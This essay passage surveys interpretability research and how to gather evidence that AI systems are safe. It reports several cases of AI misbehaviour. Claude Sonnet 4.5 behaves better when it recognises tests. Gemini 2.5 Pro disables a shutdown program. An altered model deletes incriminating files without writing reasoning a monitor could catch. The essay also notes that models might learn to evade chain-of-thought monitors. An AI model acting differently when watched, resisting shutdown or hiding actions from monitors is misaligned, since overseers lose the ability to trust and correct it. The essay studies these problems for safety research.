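When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, its misalignment rate rose from 0 per cent to at most 8 to 9 per cent, and most of the directions they suppressed gave rates between 0 and 5 per cent. Even the highest rate was below Claude Sonnet 4's, and suppression made no difference on financial crimes. Anthropic concluded that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, and that it had also improved in other ways. People often summarise the result as a fall in misalignment to 0 per cent followed by a return to roughly 8 per cent. Google DeepMind's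 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives these figures and concludes that the tests had been measuring awareness of tests instead of alignment, which is too strong a conclusion.

The rate at which the model would misbehave in real use could be higher than 8 per cent, because the suppression was only partial, or lower, because the intervention may also have impaired the model's reasoning or weakened its ethical concepts. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that the low rates of deception it measured were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025).

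The method required very little knowledge of mechanism. Google DeepMind says the most effective direction came from a single pair of sentences, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, called the approach "incredibly stupid", although he admired the work. Anthropic's researchers didn't trace a circuit, and they say they don't yet understand how recognising a test makes the model behave better. The model might be hiding what it would otherwise do, or the test might remind it of its principles. A company would want to know which, because the second is less worrying.

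In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that it appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. So far this had affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Amodei's case for looking inside

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this kind of research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He thinks a system's behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit, because deceit would make the behaviour misleading. He compares testing for deceit to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, since the answer may tell you something but isn't reliable evidence.

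Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI that would be very likely to find tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. He expected this scan to exist within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

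Amodei had some evidence that scanning a model for faults could work. Anthropic had one team plant a fault in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those teams knew there was a fault to find, whereas someone who scans a new model does not. Amodei also says researchers had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found at most about 3 per cent. A scan that finds no sign of deceit is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found one if the model were deceptive.

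Amodei doesn't want the law to require such scans yet, because nobody could specify what companies would have to do. He would require them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. So even a prominent supporter of mechanistic evidence doesn't think every system must already have it.

### The case against the search

A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the search for mechanisms was a mistake. They compare a large model to the weather. Meteorologists study fronts and pressure systems because they could never follow every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should study AI at a similarly high level.

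Their main argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, a billion times less. If an explanation that short captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. So the explanation must leave things out, and it will tend to omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

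Some sceptics of interpretability research also say that a decade of work has produced almost nothing of lasting value. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that some maps hardly changed when researchers set parts of the network to random values. In 2023 Google DeepMind spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion weights did one task, and the parts it identified worked less well after a slight change to the task's format. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a reply to sceptics in general, says the field has made progress because it has already led to many improvements, such as better network designs. That is right, but a better design doesn't show whether the system built from it should be trusted.

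The compression argument works well against the hope of a short explanation of everything a model does, but less well against an explanation of one behaviour, such as the four steps by which a small network adds. It also applies to the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. They would find patterns of activity across many neurons that represent something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. A single pattern for honesty is also an extremely compressed description, and may fail in unusual cases. But the directions that Anthropic suppressed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were patterns of this kind, so that case supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that people can make progress on safety without tracing mechanisms.

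### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the disappointment with interpretability concerns sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing that researchers adopted to deal with superposition. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity x as a sum of directions d, each multiplied by a strength f that can't be negative:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

There are usually many more directions than neurons. In a common version, training chooses the directions and strengths to make the following total as small as possible:

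(size of the error in rebuilding x)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The number λ sets the penalty for using many directions or large strengths. Suppose the two neurons that represent the features A, B and C have activity (−0.5, 0.87), the pattern for B. Strengths of 0, 1 and 0 rebuild this pattern. So do strengths of 1, 2 and 1, because equal strengths of A, B and C cancel out. But the penalty is λ for the first set and 4λ for the second, so the autoencoder will favour the first, which uses B alone.

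In this example, the simplest description is also the true one. In a real network, nobody knows the true features, and an autoencoder can reconstruct the network's activity well without finding them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

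In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test. They wanted a detector that could identify harmful requests to a chatbot, even when a request used a trick that was not in its training examples. They hoped that a detector built from a few of the autoencoder's signals would not rely on accidental features of those examples and so would work better on new tricks.

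They compared it with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the network's activity by a learned weight and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used one of the autoencoder's signals couldn't fit the training examples. A detector that used about twenty could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

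Smith and colleagues don't know whether the autoencoder missed the concept of harmful intent or the model has no single concept of it. They also found that a probe worked less well on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity than on the original, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded useful information. But the autoencoder helped them notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods.

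The probe is the better tool for monitoring a chatbot, although it explains very little. It shows that the network's activity contains information about harmful intent, but not how the network computes that information or uses it.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on "proxy tasks" that researchers can study in current models. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first.

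Google DeepMind's investigation of a model that resisted being shut down shows that researchers can find what makes a difference to a model's behaviour without examining its network's activity. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that the computer would shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown program. Although this looked like an instinct for self-preservation, the model's written reasoning seemed to show confusion about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Google DeepMind still thinks some researchers should keep trying to reverse-engineer networks.

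Richard Ngo objected in a comment on the post that people who ask in advance how their research will pay off are less likely to make important discoveries. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. He complained that much of the AI safety field no longer tries to understand the fundamental nature of intelligence, and feared that pragmatic interpretability was a step in the same direction.

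Rohin Shah, another researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from many limited improvements, and that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody finds a complete solution. Ngo then clarified that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He wants approaches that, if they work, will let people know in advance that they have worked. Shah accepts that the methods he favours might succeed without anyone knowing this in advance.

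Shah seems right that partial methods can reduce risk, but knowing in advance how a system will behave matters a great deal when deciding whether to switch it on. Ngo's examples don't show that this knowledge has to come from mechanisms, though. Astronomers could predict the return of Halley's comet without knowing what causes gravity.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to provide such knowledge before a failure occurs. A 2026 post by one of its researchers, who speaks only for himself, describes a plan to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically. If the estimate were good enough, engineers could train the network until its estimated rate of failure was acceptably low.

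A toy example shows why this is attractive. Suppose a network computes 3x + 4y from two internal quantities, x and y, and fails if the result is above 25. If x and y vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the result has a standard deviation of

√(3² + 4²) = 5.

A failure is then five standard deviations from the mean and happens about once in 3.5 million runs. A tester would need about ten million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Anyone who knows the weights 3 and 4 can calculate the failure rate without running the network.

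But the calculation depends on x and y being independent. If training has made them always equal, the result is 7x, its standard deviation is 7, and the network fails about once in 5,600 runs, over 600 times as often as the calculation predicts. ARC's researchers think that when a simple estimate fails badly, some structure in the network must be responsible. They hope to detect this structure as training creates it and use it to correct the estimate. They want to watch training because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn how it works from the finished code.

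ARC uses "mechanistic" in an unusual sense. An estimate is mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC judges an explanation by the accuracy of its estimates, so people don't have to find it illuminating and it doesn't have to name parts with recognisable roles. By this standard, an explanation has enough detail when its estimates are accurate, at least for someone who wants to know how often a system will fail.

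So far, ARC has a method that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons more efficiently than running them on random inputs. The result holds on average for networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Trained networks are harder because training creates structure, and according to the post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure. ARC has also done little work on realistic inputs or on defining what counts as good behaviour. Relying on its estimators for any current chatbot would be a mistake, but ARC is unusually clear about what would count as success.

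### Safety cases and the size of the risk

Until such estimates exist, a company has to combine weaker kinds of evidence. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers already write them for railways and nuclear power stations. A safety case for an AI system might argue that the system is incapable of serious harm. If the system is too capable for that, the company might argue that people would catch any harmful action in time, or that the system wouldn't attempt one. Evidence about mechanisms is most useful for this last claim, because a system's behaviour in tests may be misleading about what it would attempt.

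Companies can try to catch harmful actions by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic called this monitoring valuable but said it had no good way to tell how far to trust it. When the altered model deleted the incriminating files, it wrote no reasoning about doing so, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the deletion. Monitoring becomes weaker if models do more of their thinking without writing it down, or learn to write reasoning that a monitor will not flag, so a safety case that was sound for one model may not be sound for the next.

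How strong a safety case must be depends on what could go wrong. Hill took a similar view of evidence for action in medicine. Suppose each use of a system is worth £5. If a failure costs £100, the system is worth using as long as it fails less than 5 per cent of the time, and 100 tests without a failure are reasonably good evidence of that. If a failure costs £10 million, the system is worth using only if it fails less than once in two million uses. Showing this by testing alone would take about six million tests without a failure, and the system would have to be unable to distinguish any of the tests from real use.

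At that point it is reasonable to demand another kind of evidence. Evidence about the mechanism is an obvious candidate, but it may not be enough either. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that nobody is likely to become highly confident about any complex property of a complex system across many unpredictable situations. If that is right, a company that can't meet the standard should either reduce the harm a failure could do, for example by limiting what the system can access, or not use the system for that purpose.

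A system's failure to meet the standard doesn't settle why it has behaved well so far. Its makers may say that training made it honest, and critics may say that it behaves well only when it suspects a test. Nobody doubts that some mechanism is responsible, which is all the Russo–Williamson thesis would require, but the evidence may not show which one. Both theories then remain possible, and the system is still unverified. The company would have good reason to keep it away from a power station's controls, but could still let it do low-risk work such as drafting the station's newsletter.
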